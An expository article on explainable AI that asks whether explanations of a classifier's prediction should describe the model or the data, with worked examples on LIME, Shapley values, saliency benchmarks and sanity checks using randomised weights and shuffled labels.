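# Should an explanation of a prediction describe the model or the data?

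## What an explanation of a prediction can be about

An explanation of a prediction is an account of why a machine-learning model returned a particular output for a particular input, such as why it classified a photograph as showing a dog or a Titanic passenger as a likely survivor. Over the past decade or so, researchers in explainable AI have proposed dozens of methods for producing these explanations, but the researchers disagree about what an explanation should describe. Some want a description of the model that made the prediction, including its quirks, while others want a description of how the inputs relate to the outcome in the data, which should hold for any good model. The two descriptions can coincide, but when they differ, a reader who needs one and gets the other will draw the wrong conclusion.

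### Functions, labels and data

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. The input is a list of features, such as a passenger's sex, age group and ticket class, or the pixels of an image. A training algorithm chooses *f* using a dataset *D* of past cases with known labels. A prediction therefore depends on *D* as well as *x*, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, write it as a function of both.

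The Titanic passenger comes from *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010). A simple probabilistic classifier gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounts for all of the increase. Travelling third class lowers her predicted chance, and being an adult lowers it slightly. A list like this, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output, is called a feature attribution.

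The explained output is the label or score that an explanation is about. Štrumbelj and Kononenko usually explain the label with the highest score, but they note that one could just as well explain "survival = no". In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) compared explanations of a single model's probability, its log odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes over the probability of no) and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations differed on which feature mattered most, and even on whether a feature counted for or against. So two explanations can conflict simply because they are about different outputs.

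Explanations of the same output can draw on different information. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sorts attribution methods partly by the information they use. One method needs *x*, *f* and a reference input, while another needs *x*, *f* and the data distribution *D*. An explanation can also leave out the classifier. For example, a doctor could look up how often patients with these symptoms turned out to have flu, which requires *x* and *D* but not *f*.

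A model-specific explanation describes what a particular model *f* computes. If the behaviour of *f* changes, the explanation should change too, even when the data *D* stays the same. A data-specific explanation describes how the features relate to the outcome in *D*, and it should stay the same if someone replaces *f* with another model of the same data.

Methods that use *x*, *f* and *D* together are hard to classify because they can describe either the model or the data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. An attribution method that used the data distribution gave the other seven features non-zero scores. Those scores are clearly wrong as a description of *f*, but they might be acceptable as a description of the data, since a feature that the model doesn't use can still carry information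 about the disease.

### One patient, several classifiers

Suppose a patient has a temperature 2 degrees above normal and has coughed for 4 days. Five linear classifiers each multiply these two features by weights and add the results to a constant offset. A classifier predicts "flu" if its total is above zero. A feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

| Classifier | Formula | Fever contributes | Cough contributes | Total | Label |
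|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3 × fever + 0.5 × cough − 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | flu |
| f₂ | 6 × fever + 1 × cough − 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 | flu |
| f₃ | 1 × fever + 1.5 × cough − 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | flu |
| f₄ | 3 × fever + 0.5 × cough − 9 | 6 | 2 | −1 | not flu |
| f₅ | 3 × fever − 2 × cough − 5 | 6 | −8 | −7 | not flu |

f₁ and f₂ return the same label for the same reasons. The numbers in f₂ are those of f₁ doubled, so the two will agree about every patient. f₁ and f₃ also return the same label, and even the same total, but for different reasons: fever supplies three quarters of the evidence in f₁ and one quarter in f₃. Nothing about this patient's result gives the difference away. It shows up with the next patient, who has a fever of 3 degrees and no cough. f₁ returns flu (a total of 4) and f₃ does not (−2).

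f₁ and f₅ give different labels because the long cough counts in favour of flu in one and against it in the other. f₁ and f₄ have identical contributions but give opposite labels, because f₄ has a higher threshold. Someone who saw only the contributions could not work out which label the patient got. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) makes a similar criticism of explanations that consist of rates of change. These determine a function only up to an additive constant, so a complete explanation must also give the constant.

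Weight times value has the weakness of depending on where a feature's scale has its zero. If f₁ takes the thermometer reading, 39 °C, instead of degrees above normal, its formula becomes 3 × temperature + 0.5 × cough − 116. The classifier is the same, but the contribution of fever rises from 6 to 117. Sundararajan and Najmi list as a desirable property that a feature's attribution should not depend on its units or zero point. The usual fix is to measure each feature from a reference value. With a reference of 37 °C, fever gets 3 × (39 − 37) = 6 again. For linear models, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the feature's mean as the reference, which gives weight × (value − mean).

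The choice of reference input can change how an explanation divides credit among features, not only its units. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the reference is (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. If it is (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because only that feature differs from the reference. Both answers are correct, since they explain different comparisons.

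### Gradients, local approximations and Shapley values

Most classifiers of interest are not linear, so they have no weights that can be read off as attributions. Three tools for computing attributions for these classifiers come up repeatedly in the dispute.

The gradient is the simplest. It records, for each feature, how fast the explained output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. Mucsányi and colleagues raise the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 and suppose that the score for "cat" falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. The gradient for that red value is then about −0.1 percentage points per unit. One forward and one backward pass through a neural network give all these rates, so there is no need to change the pixels one by one. A saliency map is a picture of the rates, with their signs ignored and the three colour values at each pixel combined. For a linear classifier, the gradient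 is the weights, (3, 0.5) for f₁, for every patient. The rates are exact only for tiny changes, so they may not predict how the score would change if the cat were painted out of the photograph.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works with larger changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs *f* on each copy. It gives copies close to the original more weight and then fits a simple model *g*, typically linear with few terms, to the outputs:

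$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated models. For example, suppose a spam filter scores a message with two suspicious words, "free" and "winner". It returns 0.9 for the full message, 0.6 with only "free" left in, 0.5 with only "winner" and 0.1 with neither. If the full message has a weight of 1, each one-word version 1/2 and the empty version 1/4, the best linear fit has coefficients of about 0.43 for "free" and 0.33 for "winner".

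The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Reveal them one at a time, note how much the output moves when feature *i* appears, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R) \right]$$

*M* is the number of features, *R* is an order, $S^R$ is the set of features that come before *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. In the spam example, "free" adds 0.5 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.6) and 0.4 if it comes after "winner" (from 0.5 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The Shapley value of "winner" is 0.35, and the two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the model's outputs for the full message and the empty one.

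One method gives 0.43 and 0.33 and the other gives 0.45 and 0.35, from the same four outputs of the same filter. The difference is negligible in this toy case, but often not on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The harder problem is defining *v*, which requires a model output even when some features are treated as unknown. A word can be deleted, but a patient always has some temperature, so a method that treats the temperature as unknown has to substitute something for it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression (1 OR 1) to show why averaging over orders helps. Hiding either input alone leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one feature at a time credits neither. For the Shapley calculation, they treat all four combinations of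 inputs as equally likely, which makes the expected result 3/4 when neither input is known. Whichever input is revealed first adds the remaining 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each input 1/8. If unknown inputs are set to zero instead, the starting result is 0 and each input gets 1/2. Four fairness conditions single out the Shapley value as the only acceptable division, but only after someone has chosen *v*. The main options are interventional Shapley values, which fill in unknown features without regard to correlations between features, and conditional Shapley values, which take those correlations into account.

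### Faithful to the model, plausible to the reader

Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish between an explanation making sense to a human user and accurately reflecting the model, and they require a good explanation to do both. Accurately reflecting the model is faithfulness. Making sense to the user is often called plausibility, which depends on whether the explanation looks convincing to the reader.

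Dasgupta and colleagues propose ways to measure faithfulness. Suppose a program labels photographs of landscapes and justifies the label "savannah" with "contains a zebra". If ten photographs get that justification and nine of them get the label "savannah", the explanation's consistency at any of the nine is 0.9. A second measure, sufficiency, also counts zebra photographs for which the program gave some other justification, and can be higher or lower than consistency. Both measures depend on which photographs the program receives in practice, so an explanation system can be faithful in one setting and less so in another.

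An implausible explanation can still be faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation would have seemed absurd to a reader who expected theology, and that made it valuable, because it exposed a fault that a more plausible list of words would have hidden.

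An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and wrong predictions are the ones people most want explained. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) treats the correctness of an explanation as independent of the correctness of the prediction, although it reports that in experiments more accurate models tend to yield better explanations.

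### "Model-agnostic" and "model-specific"

Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "model-agnostic" because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Despite the name, each explanation depends on the model and describes only the one that supplied the outputs. For example, LIME should report mostly fever for f₁ and mostly cough for f₃.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko call a method "model-specific" if it works on only one type of model, such as reading the path through a decision tree. The sense defined earlier concerns what an explanation describes, not which models the method can handle. A method that works on any classifier can therefore give an explanation that is model-specific in this sense, and LIME normally does.

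### Two questions a reader may have

Two similar-sounding questions underlie the dispute. The first is why a particular system made its prediction. A person whom a bank has turned down for a loan wants to know what the bank's own model did with the application. The second is what in the world predicts the outcome. A biologist looking for genes that affect a patient's response to a drug doesn't care which model the laboratory uses to find them. Chen and colleagues have these two readers in mind when they argue that the right kind of attribution depends on the application.

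Not everyone thinks explanations should address the biologist's question. Robnik-Šikonja argues that outside artificial examples, the true causal relationships are almost always hidden, so only explanations of a particular model are of practical use. That conclusion seems hasty, because correlations in a dataset are not hidden, and a list of features that correlate with the outcome can be useful before anyone knows which of them cause it.

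But his caution does apply to drawing conclusions about the world from the data. In the newsgroup example, a data-specific explanation would also have picked out "Posting", because the word was associated with the atheism class in that dataset. The explanation would have been correct about *D* but useless to anyone who wanted to know how atheists and Christians write.

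## Two classifiers given the same input

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and other words from the message headers with a second classifier. Both labelled the same post correctly, but LIME traced the second classifier's prediction to words more relevant to religion. The two therefore agreed for different reasons, like f₁ and f₃ in the flu example.

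Accuracy figures can mislead people about such a pair. For a user test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original newsgroup posts and another of the same type on a cleaned copy, from which they had removed many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. The uncleaned classifier did better on held-out posts, with 94.0% accuracy against 88.6%. But those posts came from the same newsgroups and had the same kind of headers. According to the introductory post *LIME*, the word "Posting" revealed the class there too. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested both classifiers on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject. The cleaned classifier did better on these, with 69.0% accuracy, while the uncleaned one got 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

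Ribeiro and colleagues recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each one saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. A hundred people took part in each version of the test. In the most successful version, an algorithm picked posts whose LIME explanations together covered the most important words, and 89% of participants chose the better classifier, even though it had the lower held-out accuracy.

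To choose between the classifiers, the participants needed an explanation of each one, because a list of the words associated with atheism in the newsgroup posts would have been the same for both. They also had to know enough about religion to recognise that the header words were irrelevant.

The 89% is weaker evidence that LIME is faithful, because participants also did well with a cruder method, which deletes the most influential words one at a time until the label changes. The header words were so out of place that even an imprecise explanation could have exposed them. A separate experiment on product reviews is more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them.

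"Why Should I Trust You?" also reports an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 machine-learning students and professors trusted the classifier, and 12 suspected that it used the snow. After seeing which image regions LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of that change may have come from looking at the same pictures twice. A bigger problem is that the experiment relied on its designers already knowing what the classifier used. Nobody knows this for an ordinary image network, so nobody can check a saliency map against the right answer.

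### A dog in a bamboo forest

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset in which every image has two correct labels, one for an object and one for a scene. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into pictures of scenes, scaled to between a third and a half of the scene. They used ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. They trained one network on the object labels and another, with the same architecture, on the scene labels. Given a dog in a bamboo forest, the object network should return "dog" and the scene network "bamboo forest".

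Yang and Kim tested which part of the image each network needed by removing one part at a time and measuring accuracy again. They either painted the scene grey and kept the object, or restored the original scene without the object.

| Network | Object and scene | Object on grey | Scene only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so each network becomes useless without its own part of the image. Each does slightly better without the other part, which suggests that part was mostly a distraction.

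Yang and Kim did this without changing the trained networks. Some other evaluations remove pixels and then retrain the network so that it can adapt to the missing pixels. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, object that a retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image. Its accuracy then reflects the information left in the data rather than what the original network used. They call the two kinds of attribution "data-centric" and "model-centric", the same distinction as data-specific and model-specific.

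Without retraining, a network may fail on an altered image just because the image looks strange. This is a minor concern here. The object network still performed well on images with grey backgrounds, and the scene network could not have beaten guessing on them, because every object appears equally often in every scene and so provides no information about the scene.

### Measuring the contrast

A good saliency map should therefore give the dog more weight when it explains the object network than when it explains the scene network. Yang and Kim turn this expectation into a number, the model contrast score:

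$$G_c(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{|c_x|}\sum_{p\in c_x}e_p(f,x)$$

$$\text{MCS}=G_c(f_1,X)-G_c(f_2,X)$$

Here $e_p(f,x)$ is the map's score for pixel *p*, from 0 to 1, and $c_x$ is the set of pixels the object covers in image *x*. *X* is a set of correctly classified images, so $G_c$ is the average attribution of the object region. In the main comparison, $f_1$ is the object network and $f_2$ is the scene network.

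In this example with invented scores, two images each contain a pasted dog. When method A explains the object network, it gives the two dog regions average scores of 0.70 and 0.60, so $G_c$ is 0.65. When it explains the scene network, it gives them 0.25 and 0.15, so $G_c$ is 0.20. Its contrast score is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. Method B gives 0.42 and 0.38 for the object network, and 0.40 and 0.34 for the scene network, so its contrast score is 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03. A person looking at method B's maps could hardly tell which network they came from.

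In the real comparison, TCAV had the highest contrast score, followed closely by Grad-CAM. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) scores a whole concept, such as "dog", rather than individual pixels. It finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and measures how often moving the activity in that direction raises the output being explained. Grad-CAM computes gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the features are more abstract than pixels, and projects the result back onto the image as a coarse map.

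Yang and Kim also varied the importance of the dog gradually. They trained ten scene networks on images in which every bamboo forest contained a dog. For one network, dogs appeared nowhere else, which made them a strong clue to bamboo forests. For the others, dogs appeared in more and more kinds of scene, up to all ten, at which point they were no clue to the class. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the network trained with dogs only in that class, but only from 95% to 93% for the network trained with dogs in every class. The change between these extremes looks abrupt rather than gradual. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when dogs had appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by close to zero when they had appeared in more.

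The explanations from TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this pattern closely, while those from the other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation's maps changed least, and outlined the dog whether or not it mattered to the network's prediction. This method sends a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, as a gradient calculation does, but discards negative signals on the way.

### Why the metrics disagree

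The plain gradient has a low contrast score but does well on Yang and Kim's other two metrics. One of these, the input dependence rate, which uses only the scene network, is the percentage of images in which the dog gets less attribution than the scene behind it gets when the dog is absent. A random choice of region scores about 50%.

This rate measures how often a difference has the right direction, regardless of its size. On the scene network, method B gave the two dog regions 0.40 and 0.34. If it gives the bare scene 0.43 and 0.36, both differences have the right direction and its rate is 100%, despite a contrast score of 0.03. Method A gave the dog regions 0.25 and 0.15. If it gives the bare scene 0.30 and 0.10, only one difference has the right direction and its rate is 50%, despite a contrast score of 0.45. The two metrics can therefore rank the methods differently, and either ranking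 could be the useful one. Someone choosing between two networks needs a visible contrast, while someone inspecting a single network may care more about false alarms.

The third metric, the input independence rate, uses an altered image of a dog. Yang and Kim adjusted its pixels until adding the dog to a scene barely changed any of the network's scores. A method passes on a scene if adding the dog changes the attribution of the region it covers by less than 10%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. Most of the other methods gave the region much more attribution with the dog present in over 80% of the images. Some of these methods, such as integrated gradients, multiply by the pixel values, so a conspicuous patch can change the map directly. A high score proves little by itself, because a map with the same value everywhere would get 100%.

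Gevaert and colleagues compared a larger collection of metrics on eight datasets and concluded that metrics meant to measure accuracy seem to measure different properties. They also found that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. They left out Yang and Kim's three metrics because they considered them tied to a single dataset, but only two are. The third, the input independence rate, works on any network whose gradients are available.

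### What the paired networks leave open

The removal test shows that the object network relies on the dog more than the scene network does, but not which part of the dog it uses. The network might rely on the ears, the fur, or even the sharp edge left by the pasting. A map that highlights the ears and a map that highlights the tail can have the same average over the dog region, and so get the same contrast score. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the related criticism that the benchmark compares models with each other and does not measure how well a method does on one model. Yang and Kim acknowledge that the benchmark measures only relative importance and tests only for false positives. They present it as an inexpensive check to run before a study with people.

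The two networks learned different labels, so a data-specific explanation could also earn a high contrast score. Someone who never looked at either network could work out from the dataset alone that dog pixels go with the label "dog" and carry no information about "bamboo forest". The score does rule out explanations that depend only on the image, since these would be identical for both networks and score zero. To isolate the model, an experimenter has to keep the data and labels fixed and change only the network, for instance by giving it random weights or by comparing equally accurate networks trained for the same task.

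### Watermarks and edge filters

An edge filter, for example, depends only on the image, marking the places where brightness changes sharply. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used one to question a well-known success of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through a network layer by layer. In 2019, researchers applied LRP to a classifier that told horses from cars. LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class, and the researchers concluded that LRP had exposed a shortcut. Clark and colleagues asked whether the watermark would have stood out in the LRP maps even if the classifier had not relied on it.

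They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the pictures and five random starting points. The table gives each group's average score for telling dogs from cats, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

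| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks used the watermark, since their score fell by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

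Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP and integrated gradients, on the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Pixels in the watermark's position got roughly twice the attribution of an average pixel when the watermark was present and about the average amount when it was absent, whether the network had learned from the confounded or the balanced version. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method, while the version the network had learned from explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation for the edge filter and 51% for the raw pixel values. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect the salience of structures in the picture, largely independently of the model.

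The comparison of confounded and balanced networks is the most damaging evidence, because the networks behave very differently and a person looking for a shortcut would want their maps to differ too. However, the measure, average absolute attribution, ignores whether a pixel counts for or against "dog". Suppose two watermark pixels contribute +3 and +3 in a confounded network, and +3 and −3 in a balanced one. The watermark pushes the first network towards "dog" by 6 and has no net effect on the second, yet the measure is 3 for both. Signed maps might distinguish confounded networks from balanced ones.

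The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence for the conclusion. They gave the watermark more attribution than the other networks did, and Clark and colleagues count this against the methods because the watermark carried no information about the class in training. That standard is data-specific. By a model-specific standard, the watermark deserves attribution if it changes the network's output. It appears to do so, since the table shows that these networks' score fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when they were tested on images in which watermarks were more common on dogs. They had no chance to learn to ignore watermarks, so a faithful map could well highlight them.

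"Salience" is also an imprecise name for what drives the maps. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, so the maps should have stayed the same if visual salience were the cause. But for three of the five methods, the effect of the watermark mostly reversed or disappeared. One version of LRP and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did too, except in the networks trained without watermarks. These three methods seem to respond to the size of the numbers that encode the pixels. The other two still highlighted the watermark, as an edge filter does.

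Integrated gradients compares the picture with a reference image, which explains part of this reversal without implying a fault in the method. An all-zero reference is black under the usual encoding but white under the inverted one, and a pale watermark is far from black and close to white. Inverting the encoding therefore changed the comparison being explained, as in Sarpong and Commey's example. A reader who doesn't know which reference was used will still misread the map.

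A second experiment, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, varied the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, responded to both brightening and darkening only in the networks trained with brightness as a predictor, as a method should if it shows learned shortcuts.

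These results cover one standard type of network and default settings. They also leave out the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and TCAV, the methods that did best on at least one of Yang and Kim's metrics, so they can't show that attribution maps in general fail to reflect the model. The two studies overlap on integrated gradients, where both found that a conspicuous patch attracts attribution whether or not it matters to the prediction.

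### Benchmarks with a known answer

Newer benchmarks try to provide a correct attribution for a single model, which the paired networks lack. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the correct answer about the data from the correct answer about the model, and they base their benchmark on the second, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the network's output does not change just because a wingless bird is unfamiliar. A part's importance is how much the model's output drops without it. The researchers apply the same idea to black-and-white silhouettes, to time series that trace a bird's outline, and to a table with three numerical features. Their time-series classifier is rather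 inaccurate, but they argue, correctly for tests of model-specific explanations, that this does no harm because the reference answer comes from the classifier's own behaviour.

They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data, and none did well on all the data it was tested on. One measure was the overlap between a method's attributions and the reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match. The best overlap was 0.38 on silhouettes, 0.52 on time series, from a method that masks random stretches of the input, and 0.98 on the table, from the plain gradient. The ranking also depended on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap, 0.29, but the highest score, 0.93, on a measure of how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. LIME uses patches that follow the bird's outline, so it rarely assigns relevance to the background but often assigns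 it to the wrong part of the bird.

The gradient's near-perfect result is unsurprising, because the table's reference answer is the change in output when a feature decreases by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients, which used zero as the baseline for each feature, scored 0.64. Its score may be lower because it measures something different about the same model.

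The bird benchmark has a similar problem, because it removes one part at a time. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the network to recognise a species, the reference answer gives both zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's (1 OR 1) example. A Shapley value would divide the credit between the beak and the tail, and would be scored as wrong on the benchmark.

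## Explanations that survive when the model is randomised

Researchers can test a saliency method without knowing the correct attribution by destroying what a network has learned, running the method again on the same image, and seeing whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't have revealed much about what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this kind.

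### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the pixels, and makes a new map after each step until every layer is random. In the independent version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

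In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

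Random weights change the model and leave the data alone, while shuffled labels also break the relation between images and labels in the data. Different kinds of explanation should therefore respond differently:

| What the explanation describes | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| The picture alone, like an edge filter | Same | Same |
| The data | Same | Changes |
| The model | Changes | Changes |

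A data-specific explanation ought to fail the weight test, so failure is a fault only in a method that claims to explain the network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on a large network for classifying photographs and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. One of their measures of similarity was the rank correlation between two maps' pixel scores, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the scores.

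The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network was random, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and for the same architecture with completely random weights.

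Integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. When the maps kept their signs, their rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but when the signs were removed, it stayed high. The outline of a bird remained visible in the unsigned maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so a person looking at them would have thought that little had changed.

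The label test had similar results. The gradient's maps changed substantially and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but when the network had learned random labels, they still gave positive scores to most of a digit, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a network that could read digits.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge filter. They looked very similar, especially the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants. Viewers expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so an edge map can seem to confirm that the classifier works. The comparison shows that a map's convincing appearance is no evidence that it depends on the model. It can't show that a method ignores the model, since a network might rely on edges too.

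### Why random networks produce outlines

Adebayo and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the architecture. They analyse a network with a single small filter that slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the nearby pixels by the filter's weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is the sum of these values over all positions.

A one-dimensional version shows what happens. Take a strip of eight pixels with brightness 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and an arbitrary filter that multiplies the left neighbour by −2, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by 2. In the uniform parts of the strip, the total is positive, so every position counts. At the fourth pixel the total is −10 + 5 + 2 = −3 and at the fifth it is −10 + 1 + 2 = −7, so the network sets both to zero. If the strip continues at the same brightness on each side, the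 gradients for the eight pixels are:

$$1,\; 1,\; 3,\; 2,\; -2,\; -1,\; 1,\; 1$$

The edge stands out even though the filter has learned nothing. Another random filter would generally give different numbers, but they would still change near the edge, because that is the only place where the pattern of zeroed positions varies.

Multiplying the gradient by the input preserves outlines more directly. Suppose two background pixels are 0 and two digit pixels are 1. One network has gradients of 0.3, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.5 at these pixels, and another has −0.4, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.3. Gradient × input gives 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.5 for the first network and 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.3 for the second. If we plot absolute values, both maps show the digit on a blank background.

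This similarity can occur even when both maps are faithful. Measured from an all-black reference, a black pixel contributes nothing in any network, so a faithful map must leave it blank. The digit's outline in the map is therefore not evidence of something the network learned.

### The task as a hidden cause

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, go further, arguing that even guided backpropagation's failure may be due more to the test images than to the method. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contain only a digit, so the correct map for a model trained to read digits highlights that digit. A modern network with random weights can also represent the image usefully, so its map might reasonably highlight the digit too. Ordinary photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single centred object that matches the label.

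They set out the argument as a causal graph with four variables. *T* is the task, meaning a distribution of images and their labels. *X* is the image, *M* is the choice between the trained network and a random one, and *S* is the saliency map. The graph has four arrows:

- *T* → *M*, because the task determines what the trained network learns.
- *T* → *X*, because the test images come from the task.
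- *X* → *S* and *M* → *S*, because the map depends on the image and the network.

*M* and *S* are thus connected by a second route, *M* ← *T* → *X* → *S*, which has nothing to do with the network's effect on the map. Causal inference calls this a back-door path. The remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

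Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task *t* and $M'$ is a random network. If the sum includes only natural tasks, it is the original weight test. But the same image can belong to several tasks. Suppose two are equally likely, and the difference at some pixel is 0 for the familiar task and 0.6 for the other. The average is then 0.3, even though the difference on the familiar task is zero.

This objection seems better described as one about generality than about confounding. Adebayo and colleagues compared the random and trained networks on the same image, and holding *X* fixed blocks the path through *T* and *X*. The trained network still varies with the task, since a network trained to read digits and one trained for something else are different functions. A method that gives the same map for a random network and one trained network may therefore give a different map for another trained network.

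Yona and Greenfeld tested this with tasks in which a trained network should respond to different things from a random one. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. Guided backpropagation on a whole digit then gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one, although the method gives nearly the same map for a random network and a network trained to recognise digits.

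The next experiment used digit images with an added rectangle, an added empty circle or no change. One network learned to identify the change and another learned to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy on new images. For both networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked different from a random network's.

The last task used pairs of small photographs, placed in random positions. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the espresso group. Yona and Greenfeld took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on the pairs, reaching about 77% accuracy. Given an espresso and a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this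 network. They highlighted both pictures for a random network and for the network before its further training.

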